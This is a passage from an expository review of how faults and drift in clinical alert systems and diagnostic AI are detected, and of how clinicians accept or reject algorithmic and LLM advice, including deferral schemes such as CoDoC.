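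| Conditions added to a rule, apparently by accident | About 177,000 missing reminders in 850 days | Researchers saw a gap in a graph of past alerts |
| Software upgrade | About 859,000 unwanted reminders | Many users reported it immediately |
| Failure of a drug-classification service | About 70,000 unwanted reminders in 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately |

The software upgrade led the system to recommend a mammogram and a cervical smear for a two-month-old boy, an error that was obvious without statistics. The missing heart-drug reminders were much harder to notice because the rule still worked for patients who already had the old code in their records, so the number of reminders fell only gradually. One of the researchers discovered the fault when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration of the system.

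Faults that were reported quickly were not always repaired soon afterwards. The hospital took several weeks to find out why the classification service had failed. Wright and colleagues were also surprised that users often knew about faults that the software developers and the hospital's safety leaders were mostly unaware of.

Wright and colleagues then surveyed 29 senior medical information officers at American hospitals, 27 of whom had experienced at least one malfunction. Users' reports had revealed malfunctions at 83% of the hospitals, and reviews of alert performance had revealed them at 21%. The sample was small and unrepresentative. More importantly, the officers could list only malfunctions that someone had found, so the survey cannot show what share of all malfunctions users notice.

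Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, partly avoided this problem by searching five years of alert records from 226 rules at a hospital in Oregon. An expert examined graphs of each rule's activity and picked out 21 that looked abnormal. After investigation, four proved to be malfunctions, eight had legitimate explanations and nine remained unresolved. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions. Three had made alerts disappear, but the fourth had at least doubled the alerts for a group of heart patients, so clinicians do not report every excess of alerts.

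The researchers also tested control charts, which flag a rule when its alert count strays too far from its usual level or stays on one side of it for too long. The charts caught 18 of the 19 abnormal rules to which they could be applied, but they also flagged 44 others, so only 29% of their warnings matched the expert's judgement. An even smaller share led to a confirmed malfunction, since most of the rules the expert chose were not confirmed either. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* reports that six other statistical methods all found the known malfunctions in four alert systems. That is encouraging, but finding a known fault is easier than deciding which of 62 warnings to investigate.

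Clinicians can also signal a problem without filing a report, because many systems let them type a reason when they override an alert. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues studied 120 alert rules that had each received at least ten such comments at a group of Boston hospitals. They checked 4,868 comments against patients' records and the logic of the rules, and found that 62 rules were broken and 13 more needed improvement. One clinician had written "cyclosporine is eye drops!" in response to an alert that kept recommending blood tests to measure cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, in patients who used it only for their eyes.

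The system had stored the comments for audits all along, but it did not send them to anyone who could fix the rules. A student noticed by chance how angry some of the comments were.

Aaron and colleagues then tried to find the faulty rules automatically. Ranking the rules by how often clinicians commented was slightly worse than chance, with 8 faulty rules in the top 20 compared with about 12 expected in a random 20. Ranking them by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A classifier trained on labelled comments found 17 but took much more work to build. The content of the comments was therefore more useful than their number. Comments can also reveal a rule that has been faulty since launch, which monitoring alert rates cannot do because the rate never changes.

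The number of overrides also depends on more than the quality of the alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists several alerts with design problems. One appeared when physicians began to check a patient's medicines before the pharmacists had finished their part. The override rate for another varied with the number of patients and how ill they were.

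Overrides can increase when neither the algorithm nor the patients have changed. *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts the more often they see them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, partly because of fatigue and workload. If staff already ignore most alerts, a further loss of accuracy may hardly change their behaviour.

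Growing agreement is just as hard to interpret. Luis and colleagues had four readers at each of two trusts accept or reject the X-ray products' findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed at about 72% at one trust. At the other, the estimated trend rose from about 70% to about 83%, although no individual reader's change crossed the control limits. The products had not been updated. The readers may have learned when to trust them, or they may have stopped checking carefully (automation bias). A hospital that uses agreement to judge performance could therefore mistake its staff's declining attention for an improvement.

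*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if hospitals let algorithms report some X-rays without a radiologist, they can no longer compare the algorithms' reports with radiologists' as part of normal work. It says reports of harm are too rare to replace this comparison, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the algorithm has called normal. This would also uncover missed cases, which clinicians seldom complain about.

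None of these studies compared how quickly clinicians and a drift monitor noticed the same change. Wong and colleagues had nurses' complaints but no monitor. Kore and colleagues had a monitor and wrote that the changes during the pandemic were obvious to radiologists, but they did not record when any radiologist noticed. Kassakian and colleagues ran their charts years after the faults began, so the charts found faults that users had missed but did not detect them as they happened. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that clinicians are quick to report a flood of alerts or an absurd recommendation, but poor at noticing when alerts fail to appear.

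### New diseases

Doctors raised the alarm in three well-known outbreaks of unexpected diseases. On 23 August 1999, an infectious-disease specialist in Queens, New York, told the city's health department about two patients with encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. On 2 October 2001, a specialist in Florida suspected anthrax in a man with meningitis, who turned out to be a victim of that autumn's letter attacks. On 27 December 2019, Zhang Jixian, a doctor in Wuhan, reported a group of patients with an unusual pneumonia, later named Covid-19.

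People who noticed a problem did not always know its cause. Health officials first attributed the New York cases to St. Louis encephalitis, a known American disease, and took about a month to identify West Nile virus, which had never before appeared in the Western Hemisphere.

These examples also make doctors look more observant than they may be on average. Accounts of an outbreak name the doctor who raised the alarm, but doctors who saw a similar patient earlier and diagnosed something familiar usually go unrecorded. The anthrax attacks are a partial exception, because investigators reviewed earlier illnesses. Several people in New York had developed anthrax of the skin before the Florida diagnosis, and doctors had suspected a spider bite in one of them, a seven-month-old baby. In Wuhan, people had been falling ill for weeks before Zhang's report. These accounts also don't count the times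 a doctor reported a strange cluster that proved to be a false alarm. Without counts of missed cases and false alarms, nobody can calculate a sensitivity or a false-alarm rate for doctors.

Automated *syndromic surveillance* tracks counts such as emergency visits for fever, before anyone has made a diagnosis. It has the same statistical limits as a drift monitor. Suppose a city normally has 100 such visits a day. Chance alone makes the count vary by about 10 in either direction, so a system that signals at three times that variation needs about 30 extra visits in one day. Two patients with encephalitis would not trigger a signal, but a doctor who treats both may realise that two cases together are unusual. The system is better than individual doctors at detecting a disease that causes ordinary symptoms in many people across different hospitals, because no single doctor sees more than a few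 of them.

Predictions based on past patterns can fail completely. In their supplement, Finlayson and colleagues cite Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza levels in the United States. It relied too heavily on the usual seasonal pattern, so it missed the H1N1 pandemic, which began outside flu season, and later greatly overestimated ordinary influenza.

In the Covid-19 outbreak, HealthMap, an automated system that scans online news and posts, issued an alert about Wuhan on 30 December 2019, three days after Zhang's report. The comparison is less clear than these dates suggest, because HealthMap depended on text that people had written, and a notice from the city's health authorities about the pneumonia cases was already circulating online. HealthMap helped spread the news abroad quickly after doctors in Wuhan had noticed the cases.

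## How clinicians respond to an algorithm's wrong advice

Until a hospital discovers that an algorithm has become less accurate, its patients depend on clinicians to reject each piece of bad advice. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, makes clinicians less likely to do so. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, a nurse might overlook a patient's slowly rising heart rate because no alert sounded.

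### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how people respond when an algorithm does well, badly or in between (*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, AI Frontiers, 2025). In their experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases, with vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

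Participants worked with no AI help, a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations. Compared with having no AI help, they did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose that, on their own, they rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for other patients. A prediction that makes them 100% worse removes the three-point difference, so they are equally concerned about both groups. A prediction that makes them 120% worse leaves them slightly more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

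Neither the participants nor the algorithm did better on every case, and participants working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with. But when a misleading prediction accompanied a routine case, participants did not correct it and consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, or the reverse. Follow-up analyses suggested that they could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient, and do not attribute the errors to laziness or a deliberate decision to leave the judgement to the algorithm.

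On their own, the annotations had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, even though they directed attention to the patient's own data, which might have helped. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and participants followed it even when the annotations did not support it.

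The published percentages describe the best and worst predictions, so an algorithm that is usually right could still help on average. Suppose every prediction either improved performance by 60% or worsened it by 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges. The algorithm would then improve performance on average as long as fewer than 36% of its predictions were misleading. If a change in conditions raised that share from 10% to 40%, an average gain of 43% would become a loss of 7%. A hospital that tested the algorithm with its nurses only before the change would not have detected the loss.

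The study used only ten cases, and most of the participants were undergraduates. It included 12 licensed nurses, too few to show how much experience protects against a misleading prediction.

### When the cases are unfamiliar

People might become more sceptical of an algorithm when a case looks unlike those it learned from. Most experiments that test this used people without medical training.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, recruited online workers for three tasks. The workers predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or what profession a person had, based on a short biography. The algorithms for the first two tasks were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, so younger defendants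 were unfamiliar cases. The biography algorithm was trained on texts of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were unfamiliar. Each task had 1,296 participants, and every participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

The table shows accuracy on familiar and then unfamiliar cases for the algorithm and for people who had no help from it.

| Task | People alone | Algorithm alone | Algorithm's extra loss |
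|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% → 55.9% | 68.4% → 55.0% | 8.4 points |
| Committing another crime | 60.0% → 54.5% | 65.5% → 56.1% | 3.9 points |
| Profession | 63.5% → 68.4% | 84.1% → 76.6% | 12.4 points |

The algorithms lost more accuracy than the people in all three tasks. But the researchers deliberately divided the cases in the way that reduced the algorithms' accuracy most, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of an ordinary shift.

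On familiar cases, people who worked with the algorithm were less accurate than the algorithm alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases, this gap disappeared in the two tasks about defendants and shrank in the biography task, but people and algorithm together never did significantly better than the algorithm alone.

The teams caught up largely because the algorithm got worse. In the task about release terms, participants agreed with fewer of its wrong predictions when the defendant was young. The same was true of participants who never saw the predictions, so the drop can't be due to scepticism alone and must be partly because people judge young defendants differently from the algorithm. The advice drew participants towards the algorithm's mistakes on these unfamiliar cases too, since those who saw the predictions agreed with more of the wrong ones about young defendants than those who had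 no help.

Some participants could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. In the tasks about defendants, these participants found the algorithm's help more useful than those given fixed explanations did, but were no more accurate.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, found, again outside medicine, that under covariate shift people relied more on a model for the unfamiliar data, where it was less accurate, perhaps because people want more help when a case confuses them. In Liu and colleagues' biography task, participants agreed with the algorithm slightly more often on the short texts. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar reason: participants may have felt that a short text gave them too little information, although people working alone were more accurate on short texts than on long ones.

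People can also distrust an algorithm too much or too little. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people adjust an algorithm's numerical predictions. Suppose an algorithm underestimates hospital stays by one day for ordinary patients and by five days for very unusual ones. Someone who adds three days to every prediction will be two days too high for the ordinary patients and two days too low for the unusual ones. In an online experiment, participants similarly adjusted predictions for usual and unusual cases by amounts that were too close together. Those who saw both kinds of case ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those who saw only one kind.

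The researchers then told participants when a case had unusual values, when it had ordinary ones, or both. Warnings about unusual values reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35%, notes about ordinary values by 28%, and the combination by 49%. The study addresses managers, so it is uncertain whether clinicians would respond the same way, but a diagnostic algorithm could easily include similar messages. A hospital could go further and pass flagged cases to a clinician without any advice, which is a form of deferral.

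After a concept shift, however, every value may still look ordinary, so the system would mark as reliable a prediction it should have warned against.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Wrong advice misleads physicians as well as online workers, even though physicians know far more about their task. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Each participant received six accurate suggestions and two inaccurate ones. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but half of the participants believed the advice came from an AI system, and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

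Radiologists and other physicians were both much less accurate when the advice was wrong, regardless of where they thought it came from. About 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and 28% were right both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Radiologists rated the same advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but they were no more likely to resist it. Doctors who say they distrust algorithms may therefore be no less likely to be misled by their errors.

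*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that more closely resembles the case of an algorithm deteriorating in use. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

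Accuracy dropped less among clinicians who diagnose autism. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that they were right 62.5% of the time when a decision-support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it did not. They also tended to feel more confident with the tool switched on, but their confidence did not track the tool's accuracy.

The table compares the three experiments. The approximate figures for the chest X-rays follow from the published gaps and the shares of physicians who were right both times, once or never.

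| Readers | With correct advice | With wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Chest X-rays, radiologists | about 90% | about 50% | 40 points |
| Chest X-rays, other physicians | about 75% | about 38% | 38 points |
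| Autism | 62.5% | 40.0% | 23 points |

The last column can be used to estimate how much of an algorithm's deterioration reaches the patient:

clinicians' accuracy = (share of advice that is correct × accuracy with correct advice) + (share that is wrong × accuracy with wrong advice)

Suppose the share of correct suggestions falls from 90% to 70%. A clinician who copied every suggestion would lose 20 percentage points of accuracy, and one who ignored them all would lose none. By this formula, the very experienced mammogram readers would lose about 7 points, dropping from 78.6% to 71.3%, and the inexperienced ones would lose 12, dropping from 73.7% to 61.7%. The experienced readers would therefore avoid almost two thirds of the algorithm's decline, and the inexperienced ones two fifths.

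This estimate assumes that the new errors resemble those in the experiment and that clinicians do not become more suspicious as errors increase. The autism clinicians were less affected by wrong advice than the radiologists, but they also made less use of correct advice, so a small difference is not necessarily good.

Experience clearly helped with the mammograms. In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment, however, none of the measured characteristics predicted which physicians would follow wrong advice, although radiologists with more years of practice were more accurate overall. Neither experiment settles whether experience protects against wrong advice, because the mammography experiment had only 27 readers in three groups and each physician in the X-ray experiment saw only two wrong suggestions.

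The X-ray experiment also had no group that read the images without advice. Some physicians would have misread the images anyway, so the figures for wrong advice do not measure how many errors the advice caused.

### Explanations, training and citations

Explanations of an algorithm's advice could help clinicians catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when coloured overlays on the X-ray marked the areas the model had relied on.

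The researchers also built models with deliberate shortcuts, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The overlays did not prevent this, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as thin bones instead of the lungs. Clinicians had to realize that a highlighted bone meant the model was using age, but some apparently took the highlighting as a sign that the model had found something.

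The form of an explanation matters, at least when it comes from a language model. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 study in which radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, a format doctors routinely use. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped because it contains individual claims that a radiologist can check against the image.

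Training physicians to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For one group, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

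The group that received erroneous recommendations in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group with error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the loss in those three cases averaged about 28 points. Even that average includes people who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

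In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to direct physicians' suspicion to the right cases. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation. The light's colour depended on the average accuracy rating that three language models from other families gave the recommendation. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

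The researchers had planted the errors, so other models had a fair chance of spotting them. Errors caused by a change in medicine could be harder to catch this way. If a guideline changed after all four models had finished training, they might agree on the old recommendation and give it a green light.

Many language models now cite sources so that doctors can check their answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested such a system, called CORA, with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

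The table divides the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| What the physician did | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians resisted wrong answers almost every time when the sources seemed irrelevant, but only about a third of the time when a source appeared to support the answer. The second figure comes from 23 decisions. The physicians themselves rated the sources, and those CORA had already persuaded may have been quicker to see support. The experiment therefore does not prove that the citations changed their minds.

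Trusting a supported answer was usually sensible. When at least two of three physicians judged that a source supported CORA's answer, it was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. Support becomes a less reliable sign of accuracy when medicine changes, because an old guideline can fully support an answer that is now wrong, and a physician who checked the guideline would find what CORA said was there.

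### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also reject correct advice. In Chanda's study, they kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions in which CORA had the right one, and gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 in which CORA was wrong. The rates are almost identical, at about 36% and 35%, but rejecting good advice led to more wrong answers because CORA was right much more often than the clinicians when the two disagreed.

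Physicians reached the right answer in 141 of these 219 decisions, which were made under ordinary conditions. They would have been right 171 times if they had always followed CORA, and 48 times if they had always ignored it.

Suppose a change in conditions reversed the numbers, so that CORA was right in 48 of the disagreements and the physicians in 171. Always following CORA would give only 48 right answers. If the physicians accepted and resisted advice at the same rates as before, they would still get about 141. Compared with always following CORA, their partial independence lowers their accuracy while the system works well but raises it when the system fails. A hospital that measured only the physicians' current accuracy might conclude that they should defer more.

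Clinicians in the earlier experiments also rejected correct advice. The very experienced mammogram readers gave a wrong rating 18% of the time when the suggestion was correct, and the autism clinicians gave a wrong diagnosis 37.5% of the time when the tool had suggested the right one. Grove and Meehl's complaint that clinicians see too many "broken legs", or exceptions that seem to justify overriding a formula, applies here.

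Clinicians rely on advice more in some settings than in others. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying images followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but relied little on AI overall. Specialists who read images every day may trust their own judgment more than nurses do when a recommendation falls outside their usual work.

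People may also reject advice because they want to look competent. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with AI recommendations. The workers followed the recommendations less often, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The study was not done in a hospital, but a junior doctor whose seniors are watching might feel similar pressure.

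### Why bad advice is hard to recognise

While an algorithm works well, a clinician who disagrees with it is usually wrong. Suppose a clinician working alone gets 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, an algorithm gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases before and after a change that lowers the algorithm's accuracy to 75%.

| | Before the change | After the change |
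|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 230 | 350 |
| Algorithm right | 190 | 150 |
| Clinician right | 40 | 200 |

Yielding to the algorithm is correct in 83% of disagreements before the change and 43% afterwards. A clinician cannot tell from a single disagreement whether the change has happened, so a habit of yielding that was reasonable when it formed can be harmful a month later.

The clinician could notice that disagreements with the algorithm have become more common. By the formula for drift monitors, about 84 cases would be enough to detect a rise in the disagreement rate from 23% to 35%. But this works only if the clinician forms an opinion before seeing the advice. Otherwise the advice influences the opinion and hides many of the disagreements.

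Doctors normally ask a colleague for advice after they have looked at a case themselves, as Gaube and colleagues point out. Software often shows its suggestion at the start, so the doctor may anchor on it and look for signs that confirm it. Answering before seeing the suggestion does not fully protect doctors, since the physicians in Chanda's study did so and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. But it does record what they thought on their own.

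People also find it hard to stay alert for errors that are rare. Clinicians may miss an algorithm's rare mistakes through the same prevalence effect that leads them to miss cancers on mammograms. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and less skilled in their own judgement, and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

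The advice in the medical experiments was wrong far more often than a good algorithm's would be. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong in the chest X-ray experiment, 30% in the later part of the mammography experiment, and half in the affected group of the ChatGPT trial. Participants therefore had more reason to become suspicious than a doctor whose software is wrong once in 50 cases. They might also have been more careful with real patients, whom they could examine again.

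Many clinicians never learn whether the advice was right. A diagnosis may take months to confirm, and a dermatologist who accepts advice that a mole is benign may not order the biopsy that could show otherwise. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) studied what people do without such feedback. Online workers predicted whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. In the first 20 cases, which the researchers chose because people felt sure of the answer, a model agreed with the usual human answer 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. The more often the model agreed with the workers, the more they relied on it in the next ten cases.

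Clinicians whose confident answers are usually right can reasonably judge an algorithm by how often it agrees with those answers. This method fails when the clinician and the algorithm make the same mistakes. If a new scanner makes healthy lungs look infected to both the radiologist and the algorithm, they will agree more often about pneumonia, and the radiologist will trust the algorithm more even as both become less accurate.

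In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants how accurate the model had been in the first 20 cases. Participants' reliance on the model then depended mostly on that figure and little on their agreement with the model. In a hospital, the accuracy figure may come from a validation study that predates the change in conditions. A clinician who has read that an algorithm is 95% accurate might therefore dismiss disagreements that should raise doubts.

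A general warning about AI error may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 university students played clinicians and classified invented tissue samples, and reports that a warning reduced the bias participants picked up from an AI. But clinicians can't use a general warning to work out which cases to check.

Clinicians find an algorithm's advice hardest to check in the cases where they most need help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that people defer more to an algorithm as its advice becomes harder to verify. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice badly misled physicians in two cases where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lung, places where doctors often miss disease. A physician who would have missed the abnormality without the algorithm had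 no finding of their own to weigh against its advice.

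## Ways to divide the work between clinician and algorithm

Showing clinicians every suggestion an algorithm makes is risky because they often follow its advice even when it is wrong. A hospital can instead give some cases to the algorithm and the rest to clinicians, or ask clinicians for their judgement before revealing the algorithm's. The most ambitious goal is *complementarity*, which means that the team is more accurate than either the clinician or the algorithm alone.

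### When a team can beat both of its members

A clinician and an algorithm can be more accurate together than either is alone only if they make mistakes on different cases. Suppose an algorithm diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and a clinician 80%. If the clinician also misses every case that the algorithm misses, choosing between their answers can't give more than 90%. If their errors are independent, at least one is right in 98% of cases.

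The team also needs a way to tell whether to trust the clinician or the algorithm when they disagree. Knowing that the algorithm is more accurate overall is not enough, because a team that always sides with the algorithm is only as accurate as the algorithm alone.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turned this into exact conditions. They compare the clinician's initial answer, the algorithm's answer and the final decision. If the final decision departs from the clinician's answer only when the algorithm disagrees, the team beats both members exactly when two things are true:

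- *Human correction*: when the final decision sides with the clinician against the algorithm, the clinician is right more than half the time.
- *Algorithmic correction*: when it sides with the algorithm against the clinician, the algorithm is right more than half the time.

Each time the team rightly overrides the algorithm, it gains one correct answer over the algorithm, and each time it wrongly overrides it, it loses one. The same reasoning applies to the clinician's initial answers. People sometimes also change an answer on which they and the algorithm agreed, so the general formulas have another term:

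lead over the algorithm = right overrides − wrong overrides + shared errors fixed − shared right answers spoiled
lead over the clinician = right switches − wrong switches + shared errors fixed − shared right answers spoiled

Both leads must be positive. Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against seven experiments in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an algorithm's answer and then made a final decision. The last column is calculated from their counts.

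| Task | Clinicians alone | Algorithm alone | Final decisions | Overrides of the algorithm that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heartbeat patterns | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
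| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The clinician and algorithm together did better than either alone in three of the seven experiments, the three in which most of the clinicians' overrides of the algorithm were right. In all seven, clinicians who switched to the algorithm's answer were right more often than wrong. In the bleeding experiment, at least one of the two was right in 93% of cases, so choosing well between their answers could have improved the results a lot, but the clinicians chose badly.

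In the four experiments where the teams failed, they did so mainly because clinicians rejected good advice, as Grove and Meehl warned they would. Clinicians who had been wrong when the algorithm was right adopted its answer only 16% to 41% of the time. Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it. That explanation fits their counts less well, because clinicians who had been right when the algorithm was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time.

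Five of the experiments used a simulated algorithm, and the one with the largest gain used only 12 X-rays. Some margins were tiny. In the small-bowel experiment, the team fell short of the algorithm by 21 of 4,480 decisions. None of the experiments changed the conditions partway through.

### Deferral step by step

With *deferral*, either the algorithm or a clinician decides each case, which avoids these disagreements. Software scores each case, for example by the algorithm's confidence or by how unfamiliar the input is, and sends cases on the risky side of a preset threshold to a clinician. The algorithm decides the rest.

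Suppose an algorithm is right on 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while clinicians are right on 80% of both. A detector flags 70% of unfamiliar cases and mistakenly flags 5% of familiar ones. The table covers two sets of 1,000 cases, one with 100 unfamiliar cases and the other with 500.

| Type of case | Who decides | Cases (100 unfamiliar) | Right | Cases (500 unfamiliar) | Right |
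|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, not flagged | Algorithm | 855 | 769.5 | 475 | 427.5 |
| Familiar, flagged | Clinician | 45 | 36 | 25 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar, flagged | Clinician | 70 | 56 | 350 | 280 |
| Unfamiliar, not flagged | Algorithm | 30 | 18 | 150 | 90 |
| Total | | 1,000 | about 880 | 1,000 | about 818 |

With 100 unfamiliar cases, the team would get 880 cases right overall, compared with 870 for the algorithm alone and 800 for clinicians alone. With 500, the team would get 818 right, compared with 750 for the algorithm and 800 for clinicians. But the clinicians' workload would rise from 115 cases to 375, which would overwhelm a department that had cut its staff to suit the lower figure. Once more than about 61% of cases are unfamiliar, clinicians alone do better than the team, because the algorithm still decides the unfamiliar cases that the detector misses.

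The calculation assumes that clinicians judge flagged cases as well as they would on their own. If seeing the algorithm's advice cuts their accuracy on those cases to 65%, the team gets about 761 cases right when 500 are unfamiliar, fewer than clinicians alone. When 100 are unfamiliar, it gets about 862 right, fewer than the algorithm alone. A drop to 65% is plausible. The algorithm's advice would be right on 62% of the flagged cases. At the rates in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, advice of that accuracy would leave radiologists about 75% accurate and other physicians about 61%.

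When an algorithm passes uncertain cases to people, withholding its estimate may make little difference to the results. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had online participants check whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and passed uncertain cases to people together with its estimate. Leaving out the estimate worked almost as well, because an uncertain estimate added little information. However, the method assumes that the AI's stated probabilities are calibrated, so after dataset shift the AI might confidently decide cases that it should have passed on.

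### CoDoC and later tests

Google and its partners ran a large early test of deferral in medicine. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) introduced a system called CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, a preprint whose final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic algorithm without altering it, and needs only the algorithm's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past case. It uses these to estimate how often the algorithm and the clinicians are right at each score, and defers to the clinicians where they do better. Because cancers are rare in screening, the raw estimates are noisy, so CoDoC smooths them.

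The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and another reader may settle the case.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Algorithm alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
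| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

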